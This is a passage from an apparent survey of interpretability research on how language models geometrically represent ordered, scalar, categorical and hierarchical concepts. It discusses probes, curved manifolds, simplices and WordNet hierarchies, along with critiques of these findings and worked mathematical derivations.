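### Mild and extreme adjectives

Adjectives such as "pretty", "beautiful" and "gorgeous" also form a scale of intensity. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, looked for a direction that encodes this intensity in BERT, an early language model from Google. They subtracted the activation for the mildest adjective on a scale from the activation for the most extreme one, and averaged the differences over many scales. They then ranked other adjectives by their cosine similarity to this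 average.

No test scale shared its mildest or most extreme word with the scales used to compute the direction. The best versions still ordered 65%, 74% and 93% of adjective pairs correctly on three datasets. Ranking by word frequency alone, with rarer words counted as more intense, gave 58%, 61% and 75%. The 65% is low partly because that dataset has many ties, which a continuous score almost never predicts. A direction computed from one pair, "awesome" minus "good", did nearly as well as the averaged directions.

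Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity Pragmatics*, repeated the test with two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa, a related model. Their best accuracies on the three datasets were 70%, 75% and 97%. On the second dataset, the smaller RoBERTa ordered 75% of pairs correctly when the input was a list of all the adjectives on the scale, but only 65% when each adjective appeared in its own sentence, which was below the 69% of a plain word embedding.

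The direction from mild to extreme words for beauty helps to rank words for size or temperature by intensity. The differences between mild and extreme words on these scales therefore share a component, as the differences between male and female words do. But a correct ranking requires only that intensity tends to increase along the direction, so the adjectives on a scale could still lie on a curve or differ mostly in other respects.

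### Why the probes did not settle the shape

A flexible probe outperforms a linear one only if a weighted sum cannot recover some of the information. A weighted sum can recover all of it even when the points lie on a curve. For example, a linear probe can read $x$ perfectly from points on the parabola $y = x^2/3$, so no other probe can do better. Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison of probes therefore tests whether the coordinate is linearly decodable, not whether the centroids lie on a line.

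Gurnee and Tegmark themselves considered a more basic problem. The model might have a separate, unrelated direction for each country. A probe could then weight each direction by the country's latitude and appear to find a map that the model does not have. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would give an error of 50%. In the largest model, the error rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right place.

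Probes for dates did much better on the same test. Leaving a century out of the fitting data raised the error for historical figures only from 11.5% to 11.9%, and leaving out a decade raised it for artworks from 10.5% to 12.2%. If each decade had its own unrelated direction, a probe fitted without the 1970s would have no basis for placing a song from 1975. The result therefore counts against a simplex of decades, but it is equally consistent with a smooth curve and a straight line, since a probe can interpolate along either.

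Modell used the same data on artworks and places and found that release dates lie on a curve. At every layer of Llama 2 7B, the function of the release date that a linear probe predicts best is almost exactly the date itself, which agrees with the earlier study. The curve shows up only in the other functions of the date that a probe can predict.

The network's representations of places in the United States also lie on a curved surface. If the surface were flat, linear probes could predict only latitude, longitude and weighted sums of the two. Modell found at least three functions of location that probes predict well, and the best of them had a higher $R^2$ than latitude or longitude. After a rotation that makes each function zero in as many places as possible, many of the 32 leading functions corresponded to individual states.

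### A cycle with two ends

Karkada and colleagues explain the curve by translation symmetry, the same assumption that produced the circle of months. In Wikipedia, how often two years appear together depends mainly on the gap between them, and falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows. Unlike December and January, which are neighbours, the first and last years of a range are far apart.

Suppose the values are closely and evenly spaced on a scale from −1 to 1, and that co-occurrence falls off as $e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}$. For the years 1700 to 2020, a width of $\sigma = 0.5$ corresponds to 80 years. As with the seasons, we need the patterns that the co-occurrence table only stretches. For a continuous range, these are functions $\phi(x)$ that satisfy

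$$\int_{-1}^{1} e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}\,\phi(y)\,dy = \lambda\,\phi(x).$$

Differentiating both sides twice gives $\phi'' = -k^2 \phi$, whose solutions are sine and cosine waves, with

$$\lambda = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}.$$

The strength $\lambda$ of a wave has the same form as on the circle, so slow waves are again the strongest. But the waves no longer have to complete a whole number of periods, and the two ends of the range determine $k$ instead. For the sine waves $\sin(kx)$, $k$ must satisfy $\tan k = -\sigma k$, and the smallest positive solution always lies between $\pi/2$ and $\pi$. Cosine waves have a similar condition once we subtract the mean of all the vectors.

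On a circle, sine and cosine waves come in pairs of equal strength because the cycle can start anywhere. A range with two ends has no such freedom, so each wave has its own strength and one direction can dominate. To find out how far it dominates, we divide the first $\lambda$ by the total variance, which is

$$V = 2 - 2\sigma + \sigma^2\big(1 - e^{-2/\sigma}\big).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$, the slowest wave has $k = 2.289$ and $\lambda = 0.433$, and the total variance is 1.245. The best single line therefore captures $0.433/1.245 = 35\%$ of the variance, and the next two directions capture 20% and 11%.

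| Width $\sigma$ | Best line | Second direction | Third direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 52% | 18% | 8% |
| Very large | 61% | 15% | 7% |

These percentages are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a model. As the width grows, the strengths of the waves approach the ratio $1 : \tfrac14 : \tfrac19 : \dots$, and the share captured by the best line approaches its upper limit of $6/\pi^2$, or 61%. So under this theory, the best line captures more of an ordered range than of a cycle, where it captures 27% at width 0.5, but an ordered range never comes close to lying on a straight line.

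The best line does not keep the values in order. At width 0.5, position along it is proportional to $\sin(2.289x)$, which rises only between $x = -0.69$ and $x = 0.69$. If the range represents the years 1900 to 2000, the position falls until 1916, rises until 1984 and then falls again, so 2000 lands at the same point as 1969. The second direction separates these two years. In the plane of the two directions, the values trace a horseshoe-shaped curve, and the faster waves add ripples in further dimensions.

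Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Unlike the predicted curve, the curve for word vectors has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrence with other years no longer depends only on the gap between them. Gemma processes a year digit by digit, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have more similar activations than the theory predicts.

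The theory also works reasonably well for maps. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them, and calculated the leading patterns numerically because states are not evenly spaced. The calculated patterns vary slowly across the country and resemble those in word vectors and Gemma. For Gemma, the researchers had to leave out the strongest pattern, which mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

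Other ordered quantities also appear to lie on curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama 3.1 8B's activations for temperatures, ages and other concepts along their leading directions, and found smooth curves. When they moved an activation gradually from one temperature's centroid to the next, the temperature the model described also changed gradually. The evidence for curvature is visual and comes from a few templates, and the paper does not report how much of the variance the best straight line explains.

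### Reading a curve with a straight probe

A probe can predict a date well even though the best line captures only a third to a half of the centroids' variance. It needs only one weighted sum that follows the date, however much the centroids vary in other directions.

Karkada and colleagues worked out how well a probe can recover a coordinate from the slowest waves. Their exact result is for a cycle. With many values, a probe on the first $R$ pairs of sine and cosine waves recovers a share of the coordinate's variance equal to

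$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\sum_{n=1}^{R}\frac{1}{n^2}.$$

That is 61% for one pair, 76% for two and 83% for three. A cycle is a hard case because the coordinate drops from its highest value to its lowest where the numbering restarts, and smooth waves reproduce a jump poorly.

A range with two ends has no jump, and the formulas for its waves give much higher figures. At width 0.5, a probe on the first direction alone recovers 92% of the variance of the coordinate, even though the positions turn back near the ends. The second direction adds nothing because its wave is symmetric about the middle of the range, but adding the third brings the total to 98%. At width 2, the first direction recovers 97%. These figures ignore noise, but they show that we should expect an $R^2$ of 0.9 from a curve whose best line captures 35% of the variance.

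Real word vectors behave similarly. Karkada and colleagues fitted probes to half the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested them on the other half. Adding faster waves made the predictions more precise, until there were as many directions as training years and the probe began to overfit.

Curvature therefore does little harm if a later layer uses only the approximate date. It also makes other information linearly decodable, such as whether a song is from the 1970s.

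To test whether the model uses the curve, Modell steered along it. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he added the vector for a target year to the activation at the end of the title and recorded how likely the model was to give a release date within two years of the target. Steering in the earlier layers raised this probability, most around layers 8 and 14 of 32. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and had disappeared by layer 20. It also depended heavily on the target year. Modell compared the steered runs only with unsteered ones, so the experiment does not show whether steering along a straight line would have worked just as well.

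### Counting characters

Co-occurrence statistics cannot be the whole explanation, because models also represent ordered quantities that the text never mentions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, a number the text never states.

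According to the summary in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026), the character counts lie on a curve. Each sparse autoencoder feature responds to a limited stretch of it, much as a place cell in an animal's brain responds to particular locations. Attention heads then rotate and align the curve to compute the distance to the end of the line.

A curve has an advantage for this task because it can keep neighbouring counts further apart than a straight line of limited length. The length is limited because models rescale activations before each layer uses them. Suppose a model must distinguish 100 counts, with every centroid within a distance of 1 from the origin. Neighbouring counts are 0.020 apart on a straight line from −1 to 1. They are 0.048 apart on three quarters of a circle of radius 1, where the remaining quarter keeps the first and last counts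 from meeting.

Ripples increase the distance further. Suppose the curve also turns five times as fast in two extra dimensions:

$$x(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos5\theta,\ \sin5\theta).$$

Every point still has length 1, but neighbouring counts over the same range of $\theta$ are now 0.17 apart, more than eight times as far as on the line. Noise that shifts activations by about 0.05 leaves counts on the line too mixed up to tell apart, while most of those on the rippled curve remain distinct.

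This arrangement requires three more dimensions and makes the pattern of distances less orderly. Counts whose angles differ by 72 degrees have identical fast coordinates, so they are closer together than some counts whose angles differ by less. A straight line is therefore more attractive when a quantity has few values or when only rough differences matter.

### Four ordinal tasks

Bassi and Tomar tested whether other ordered variables also form curves. They chose four tasks, one of which has two variables, and three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. The variables were:

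- how many brackets enclose a token, from 0 to 10
- how far a line of Python code is indented, from 0 to 5 levels
- the row (0 to 14) and column (0 to 8) of a cell in a text table
- the order of magnitude of a number, from 0 for single digits to 8 for hundreds of millions

For each variable, they computed the centroid of each value and counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variance between centroids. They also fitted linear probes and tested them on held-out tokens.

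| Variable | Directions for 90% of the variance | Held-out probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% accuracy |
| Table column | 1 | 98–100% accuracy |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 94–95% accuracy |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% accuracy |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 |

The figures for bracket depth and table columns apply to the middle and later layers. Probes predict indentation almost as accurately as table columns, although indentation takes up more dimensions.

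Bassi and Tomar propose that local computability explains the differences. A variable is locally computable if the token itself determines its value. They classify bracket depth and table columns as locally computable and argue that the model's first layer can place such tokens at the right point in the representation. Indentation and table rows require the model to combine information from several positions in the text, which leads to representations with more dimensions. Order of magnitude depends on the meaning of the text, and its representation has no clear shape. They call this classification tentative because it rests on only four tasks.

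Bracket depth is a poor example of a quantity that lies on a straight line. In Gemma 2 2B, the centroid for depth 0 has a distinct direction, while the centroids for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. The single direction for bracket depth may therefore encode little more than the binary concept of whether a token is inside brackets.

A single outlier can make the centroids pass the 90% test even when the rest have no order. Suppose the centroids for depths 1 to 10 are the corners of a regular simplex with sides of length 1, so they are all equally far apart, and depth 0 lies 10 units from their centre, perpendicular to the simplex. The squared distances from the overall mean then add up to 90.9 along the line to depth 0 and 4.5 in all other directions, so the best line captures 95% of the variance.

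The probe results also suggest that the eleven bracket depths are not neatly spaced along a line. The probes' accuracy was at least 99% on the training tokens but only 53% to 57% on held-out ones, though that is still well above the 9% expected by chance. Bassi and Tomar attribute the gap to shortcuts, because particular bracket characters tended to appear at particular depths in the training data.

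These variables may also not belong in their proposed groups. A closing bracket looks the same at every depth, so its depth depends on all the brackets before it. A table cell's column likewise depends on the number of separators earlier in the row, unless the cell's contents reveal it. By contrast, the order of magnitude usually follows from the number as written, even if the model reads it digit by digit, yet it needs the most dimensions. Table columns remain the best candidate for a line because their probes work on held-out tokens, but a high share on one direction does not prove that the columns are in order along it.

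To check that the leading directions matter, Bassi and Tomar replaced an activation's components along the top three with those from a token with a different value. For indentation in Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while replacing components along three random directions had almost no effect. The information is therefore concentrated in a few dimensions. However, the test measured only the probe's accuracy, not the effect on the model's output.

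The shape also depends on the model. In Qwen3 4B, the first direction's share of the variance for indentation jumps to nearly 100% in the middle layers, while in the Gemma models it stays around half. Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the distances between centroids, on a scale where 0 means the head preserves their pattern. The highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models, although probes were equally accurate in all three.

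The jump in Qwen may not reflect indentation. The first direction's share of the variance also reaches 95% or more at some layer for bracket depth, table rows and order of magnitude. This happens for order of magnitude even though the heads that rearranged its centroids most did not keep them in order. A single coordinate with very large values could cause this, since it would dominate the variance for any variable.

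## How are unordered categories and hierarchies arranged?

Concepts such as kind of animal, country and profession have many values and no natural order, so neither a line nor a circle suits them. If all $k$ values of a concept differ equally from one another, their centroids form a regular simplex, and the best single line captures only $1/(k-1)$ of the variance between them. Many of these values also belong to hierarchies, in which a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. A hierarchy could bring related values closer together, which would concentrate the variance in fewer directions.

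### Features and contrasts

The theory behind the male-female direction only covers concepts whose words come in pairs, such as "king" and "queen". "Dog" has no obvious counterpart among birds, let alone among things that are not animals. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to such cases in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They distinguish a binary feature, which a word either has or lacks, such as being an animal, from a contrast between two named alternatives, such as mammal and bird. One value of a binary feature covers everything that lacks the feature, so "not an animal" includes both sandwiches and diamonds.

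Adding the vector for "animal" to the last-layer activation should make animal words more likely. As before, it should not affect causally separable concepts, such as the language of the text. Park and colleagues also require that it not affect subordinate concepts, which only distinguish one animal from another. If the vector also favoured mammals over birds, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

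This requirement gives the direction a length. Let $u$ be a unit vector in the direction for "animal" and $g(y)$ the output vector of word $y$, in a space transformed so that the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product. Adding $u$ to the activation changes the log-odds of "dog" over "parrot" by $u \cdot (g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{parrot}))$. This change must be zero, so the two words have the same dot product with $u$. The same argument applies to any two animals and to any two words that are not animals. The dot product can therefore take only two values, and it is higher for animals. Park and colleagues move the origin of the space so that the lower value is zero:

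$$u \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The vector for "animal" is then defined as $\ell_{\text{animal}} = b\,u$, which has length $b$. Its dot product with every animal word's vector is $b^2$, its own squared length. If there are as many linearly independent features as dimensions, a single origin works for all of them.

Once features have lengths, they can be added and subtracted. The contrast from mammal to bird, for example, is the difference $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}$.

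### Animal, mammal, bird and dog

Suppose the vocabulary has four animals, "dog", "cat", "parrot" and "eagle", and each has its own coordinate. "Dog" is at $(1,0,0,0)$, "cat" is at $(0,1,0,0)$, and so on. All other words have zeros in these four coordinates. The following vectors meet the definition.

| Concept | Vector | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ | $\tfrac14$ |
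| Mammal | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, 0)$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| Bird | $(0, 0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| Dog | $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ | $1$ |

The dot product of the mammal vector with "dog" is $\tfrac12$, its squared length, and with "parrot" it is 0.

The offset from animal to mammal is $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$, which is orthogonal to the animal vector. The offset from mammal to dog is $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 0, 0)$, which is orthogonal to the mammal vector, the animal vector and the animal-to-mammal offset. The difference between the mammal and bird vectors is also orthogonal to the animal vector.

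Park and colleagues prove that these right angles follow from the definition. The offset from animal to mammal separates mammals from other animals, so it represents a concept subordinate to "animal". If the animal vector were not orthogonal to this offset, steering towards "animal" would also change the odds between mammals and other animals, which the definition rules out. By the same reasoning, the contrast from plant to animal is orthogonal to the contrast from mammal to bird. Each step down the hierarchy therefore adds a component orthogonal to the earlier ones, so more specific concepts have longer vectors.

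A category such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors of the category's values. The definition also allows arbitrary categories, such as {dog, sandwich, running}, one of the paper's examples.

The polytope is a simplex only if the values are mutually exclusive and the model can produce any probability distribution over them. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along it to make fish more likely would also change the odds between mammal and bird. A model that can make fish more likely without changing those odds must therefore place the three vectors at the corners of a triangle. By the same argument, $k$ values form a simplex that spans $k-1$ dimensions.

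The theorem does not imply that the corners of the simplex are equally far apart. The share $1/(k-1)$ is therefore only a lower limit on what the best single line captures, and the line can capture more when the distances are unequal.

### More than 900 concepts from WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory with WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges these sets in a hierarchy. For each set, they collected its words and those of all the sets below it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the sets with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

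To estimate a concept's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for a direction along which a group stands out while its members stay close together. If $m$ is the mean of the output vectors of the concept's words and $C$ is their covariance matrix, then

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{C^{\dagger} m}{\|C^{\dagger} m\|}, \qquad \ell = (\tilde{g} \cdot m)\,\tilde{g},$$

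where $C^{\dagger}$ is a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. It gives less weight to directions in which the concept's words differ from one another. Since 50 words say little about a covariance in 2,048 dimensions, the researchers used a standard correction that pulls the estimate towards equal variance in all directions. The plain mean $m$ gave similar vectors, but the positions of individual words along them varied more.

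They fitted each vector to 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. They scaled the positions so that words with the feature should be at 1 and other words at 0. For most concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the average for the held-out words also fell to about 0. The results were similar for verb concepts in Gemma and noun concepts in Llama 3 8B.

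They also computed how adding the vector for a contrast to an activation changes the log-odds between words. The table gives the mean change and its standard deviation over all word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change for its own words | Subordinate contrast | Change for those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
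| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the subordinate contrasts barely change, as predicted. The log-odds for individual words do change, and a change of 1.22 multiplies the odds by 3.4. The theory requires no change for any pair, so it holds here only on average. The vectors were also fitted to all the words, including those used to measure the effect. Because the change in log-odds is the same for every prompt, the experiment tests how the output vectors are arranged rather than how the model behaves.

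Finally, the researchers measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the offset from parent to child. With the causal inner product, it was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, so the two were nearly perpendicular, but this did not hold with the ordinary inner product.

### Nonsense categories

Two forum posts questioned whether these results reveal anything about language models. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and a longer follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the original code on other groups of words. One set in the first post consisted of five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each, with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine" in the same category. These categories produced the same right angles as the animals and also formed simplices. The follow-up found the same geometry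 for animal categories when it replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

Whitening turns the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product by stretching the space until the output vectors vary equally in every direction. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors orthogonal and equally long, as in the example with four animals.

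That example doesn't depend on dogs resembling cats. If we instead put "dog" and "eagle" in one category and "cat" and "parrot" in another, the category vectors would be $(\tfrac12, 0, 0, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. The offset from the animal vector to the first would be $(\tfrac14, -\tfrac14, -\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, which is still orthogonal to the animal vector. With fully whitened words, the theorem holds for any system of categories, including ones that nobody uses.

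Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be orthogonal. But random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, because their cosines average 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.022.

Simplices arise by chance even more easily. Three random points almost never lie on one line, and four almost never lie in one plane. In general, $k$ random vectors almost always form a simplex if the space has at least $k-1$ dimensions, so a plot showing a simplex is not evidence that the model treats the words as a category.

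The other set of words in the posts covered six emotions. Words for joy were spread around zero along the sadness vector, although one might expect them to point in the opposite direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* concludes that a transformation with this effect is unsuitable for studying concepts.

This objection is weaker than the one about nonsense categories. A feature vector for sadness is supposed to give zero for every word that isn't sad, so it cannot by itself distinguish an opposite, such as "bliss", from an unrelated word, such as "table". The opposition between joy and sadness should appear in the contrast, $\ell_{\text{joy}} - \ell_{\text{sadness}}$, which has joyful words at one end and sad words at the other.

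A reader's comment under the longer post adds that the original plot of animals and mammals could hardly have looked different, because the words for mammals helped determine both the animal and mammal vectors and so were bound to score highly on both.

### What the controls rule out

One of Park and colleagues' controls supports the critics. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the offsets from parent to child were still orthogonal to the parents. They explain this by the nesting of the word lists, in which all of a child's words also belong to its parent. Suppose a parent has $N$ words whose vectors are orthogonal and have squared length $d$, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The parent's squared length is then $d/N$, and so is its dot product with the child, however many words the child has. The offset's dot product with the parent is therefore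 $d/N - d/N = 0$, even if the words have nothing in common.

In another control, the researchers replaced the true parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. They took this as evidence that the right angles are not a by-product of high dimension. But the cosine would move away from 0 even if all unrelated concepts were orthogonal, because when the random concept's vector $\ell_r$ is orthogonal to $\ell_{\text{child}}$ and equally long, the cosine between $\ell_r$ and $\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_r$ is −0.71. The control shows that a child's vector contains its parent's vector, which nested word lists guarantee.

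In a better control, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that a child concept's sample was no longer part of its parent's. The cosines for the real output vectors stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled vectors dropped to around −0.2.

The same averages of random vectors predict a drop of about this size, with a cosine of −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.14 for one with a fifth. Real categories avoid the drop because their words resemble one another, so it matters little which ones are in the sample. This control therefore confirms the earlier finding from held-out words that the words of a WordNet category share a component that extends to words the researchers did not use. The forum posts do not report a held-out test for their nonsense categories, but the shuffled vectors serve as one, and the held-out words fell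 to 0 in that case.

In Gemma, concepts that are close in WordNet, such as mammal and bird, have similar vectors, as measured by cosine similarity. After shuffling, the vectors of sibling concepts were nearly orthogonal, and only concepts with shared words had similar vectors.

Park and colleagues' theorems do not strictly imply that siblings overlap, though the researchers expect them to because both contain the parent's vector. In the example with four animals, mammal and bird both contain the animal vector, but their offsets point in opposite directions and exactly cancel the overlap. The measured overlap, which is the best evidence that Gemma represents the hierarchy, probably means that words for birds have a positive dot product with the mammal vector, whereas the theory predicts zero.

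The right angles and simplices are therefore not evidence of a hierarchy in the model. The criticism does not refute the findings that the words of a real category share a direction and that related categories have similar directions.

### A hierarchy from word counts

If the hierarchy is real but the right angles are uninformative, we need a theory that predicts something more specific. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the approach that explained the circle of months. They assume that how often two words appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet. In their data, the average falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$, and they fit it with

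$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

Each additional step reduces the figure to 29% of its previous value.

One of their examples is a small tree in which "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". The four words at the bottom are enough to show how the theory works. "Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, while "flower" and "bird" are four steps apart. In the order flower, tree, bird, fish, the table is

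$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.967 & 0.166 & 0.014 & 0.014 \\ 0.166 & 1.967 & 0.014 & 0.014 \\ 0.014 & 0.014 & 1.967 & 0.166 \\ 0.014 & 0.014 & 0.166 & 1.967 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This table stays the same when we swap two branches, such as "flower" and "tree", or all plants and all animals, just as the table for the months stayed the same when the year started at a different point. The patterns that the table only stretches are therefore contrasts between branches, apart from one constant pattern that does not affect the arrangement. The pattern $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ separates plants from animals and has a strength of 2.11. The patterns $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, -1)$ separate flowers from trees and birds from fish, and each has a strength of 1.80.

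Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any regular tree, in which every split has the same number of branches, as long as co-occurrence falls with distance. The leading contrast for a large branch is then at least as strong as the one for a smaller branch inside it, so the main directions of the word vectors divide the hierarchy from coarse to fine. WordNet follows this pattern only approximately because its branches differ in size and shape.

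They tested the prediction on thousands of 15-word trees drawn from WordNet, each with two branches at every split. They left out words with several meanings and words that Gemma splits into more than one token. For each tree, they compared the leading directions predicted by the theory with those of word vectors and of Gemma 2B's output vectors. Both matched the theory much better than trees with shuffled labels did. Gemma's vectors matched with and without whitening, the transformation that the forum posts criticised.

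The theory also reproduces the right angles between parents and offsets. Nava and Wyart computed vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated the test with separate 70% samples. The cosines were close to 0, though not exactly 0 even without noise. They conclude that a model can show this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies. Their proofs cover only vectors that come directly from word counts, and the agreement with Gemma is empirical.

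For male and female, the main test was whether the step from one value to the other is parallel for different pairs of words. The fitted curve gives a cosine of only 0.08 between the steps from "flower" to "bird" and from "tree" to "fish", although both lead from plant to animal. Nava and Wyart do not discuss this consequence. Most of each step reflects differences specific to the individual words, so the direction from plant to animal becomes clear only when we average over many words, as the WordNet experiment did with at least 50 per concept. The plant–animal contrast has two values, as gender does, but its direction accounts for far less of the difference between any two words.

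### Intermediate layers and longer names

The evidence so far concerns output vectors of single tokens. Most names have several tokens, and a model must work out from context that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies of such names in the middle layers of four models. Their data cover places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms, with up to four levels below the top. Cairo, for example, belongs to Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa. They kept only the facts that each model got right in a multiple-choice test.

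Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, approximates the model's own computation. When the model reads "Osaka" and predicts "Japan", its later layers transform the activation for the city into one for the country. The researchers approximate this step by a linear map, averaged over eight examples:

$$R(s) = W s + b,$$

where $s$ is the child's activation in an earlier layer and $R(s)$ estimates the parent's activation in a later one. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a vector that activations for Japanese places should resemble. A city then belongs to the country whose vector has the highest dot product with the city's activation. The researchers fit a separate map for each level of each domain and test it on other branches of the hierarchy, for instance fitting on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

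The test of whether the model uses these vectors subtracts the vector for the true parent and adds the vector for another. An intervention succeeds if the model then assigns the new parent a higher probability than the old one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table compares the method with a simpler one that uses the average activation of a parent's children.

| Domain | Correct parent, linear map | Correct parent, average | Successful steering, linear map | Successful steering, average |
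|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 41% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 47% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 35% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% | 18% |

Category averages did much worse than the better vectors, particularly for steering, so they are not always a good guide to the directions that affect the output. Even the better vectors often failed to steer the output. They could make a model treat Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but LeBron James remained a basketball player. In Qwen3 14B, the vectors identified the parents of organisms with 80% accuracy on the examples that all four models knew, but only 12% of interventions succeeded.

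The levels are also less tightly linked than a tree would suggest. Each level has its own map, so answers at different levels can contradict each other. For example, Llama correctly placed "dolphin" among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but assigned it to fish instead of mammals.

Sakata and colleagues varied how many dimensions the backward map could use. Results were best at about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120. This is a small part of the space but far more than one direction. However, they used the same number for every level of every domain, so it doesn't measure the dimension of any particular category. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used 160 dimensions both when the parents were 168 countries and when they were five continents, although a simplex with 168 corners spans 167 dimensions and one with five corners spans four.

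Domains mostly do not share these dimensions. A map fitted to one domain could often identify parents in another, but steering with it was much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. The parts of the activation that the maps use also overlapped less between domains than within them. This fits the theory of Nava and Wyart, in which separate branches have separate directions, so that the contrast between flowers and trees, for example, is orthogonal to the one between birds and fish.

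According to Sakata and colleagues, the domains nevertheless have similar shapes. In each domain, the vectors cluster by branch, such as Africa or Asia, and are often arranged by level within a branch. They compared the shapes using persistent homology, which records how clusters merge and loops form as one connects points that are farther and farther apart. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text.

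This comparison is not entirely fair, because the points for the hierarchical domains are averages that were passed through a fitted map and scaled to equal length, while the nouns are unprocessed activations. The processing could account for some of the similarity. It could also account for some of the arrangement by level, since the vectors at different levels come from different maps.

### Number of values and depth

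A category with $k$ values needs at most $k-1$ dimensions, and it needs all $k-1$ if the model can vary the values' probabilities freely. A category with more than two values can be encoded along a single direction only if something else, such as an order, arranges the values along a line.

The depth of the hierarchy determines which directions are strongest, but it does little to concentrate the variance. Suppose every branch splits in two, and let $x$ be the factor by which co-occurrence falls over two steps. For four words at the bottom of such a tree, the best single line captures

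$$S = \frac{1 + 2x}{3 + 2x}.$$

Nava and Wyart's fitted curve has $x = 0.085$, which gives 37%, barely more than the 33% for four unrelated values. The table extends the calculation to deeper trees and adds the limit in which co-occurrence hardly falls with distance.

| Values at the bottom | Levels of splits | Unrelated values | Fitted curve | Very slow decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 33% | 37% | 60% |
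| 8 | 3 | 14% | 16% | 41% |
| 16 | 4 | 7% | 7% | 31% |

These shares come from the theory. None of the studies reports what share of the variance between an unordered category's values the best line captures in a model. But even in the most favourable case, the share falls as the tree grows.

A hierarchy is more compatible with single directions if we consider one split at a time, such as plants versus animals. In a regular tree, the leading contrast at a split into $b$ branches needs $b-1$ directions, so a split into two branches needs one.

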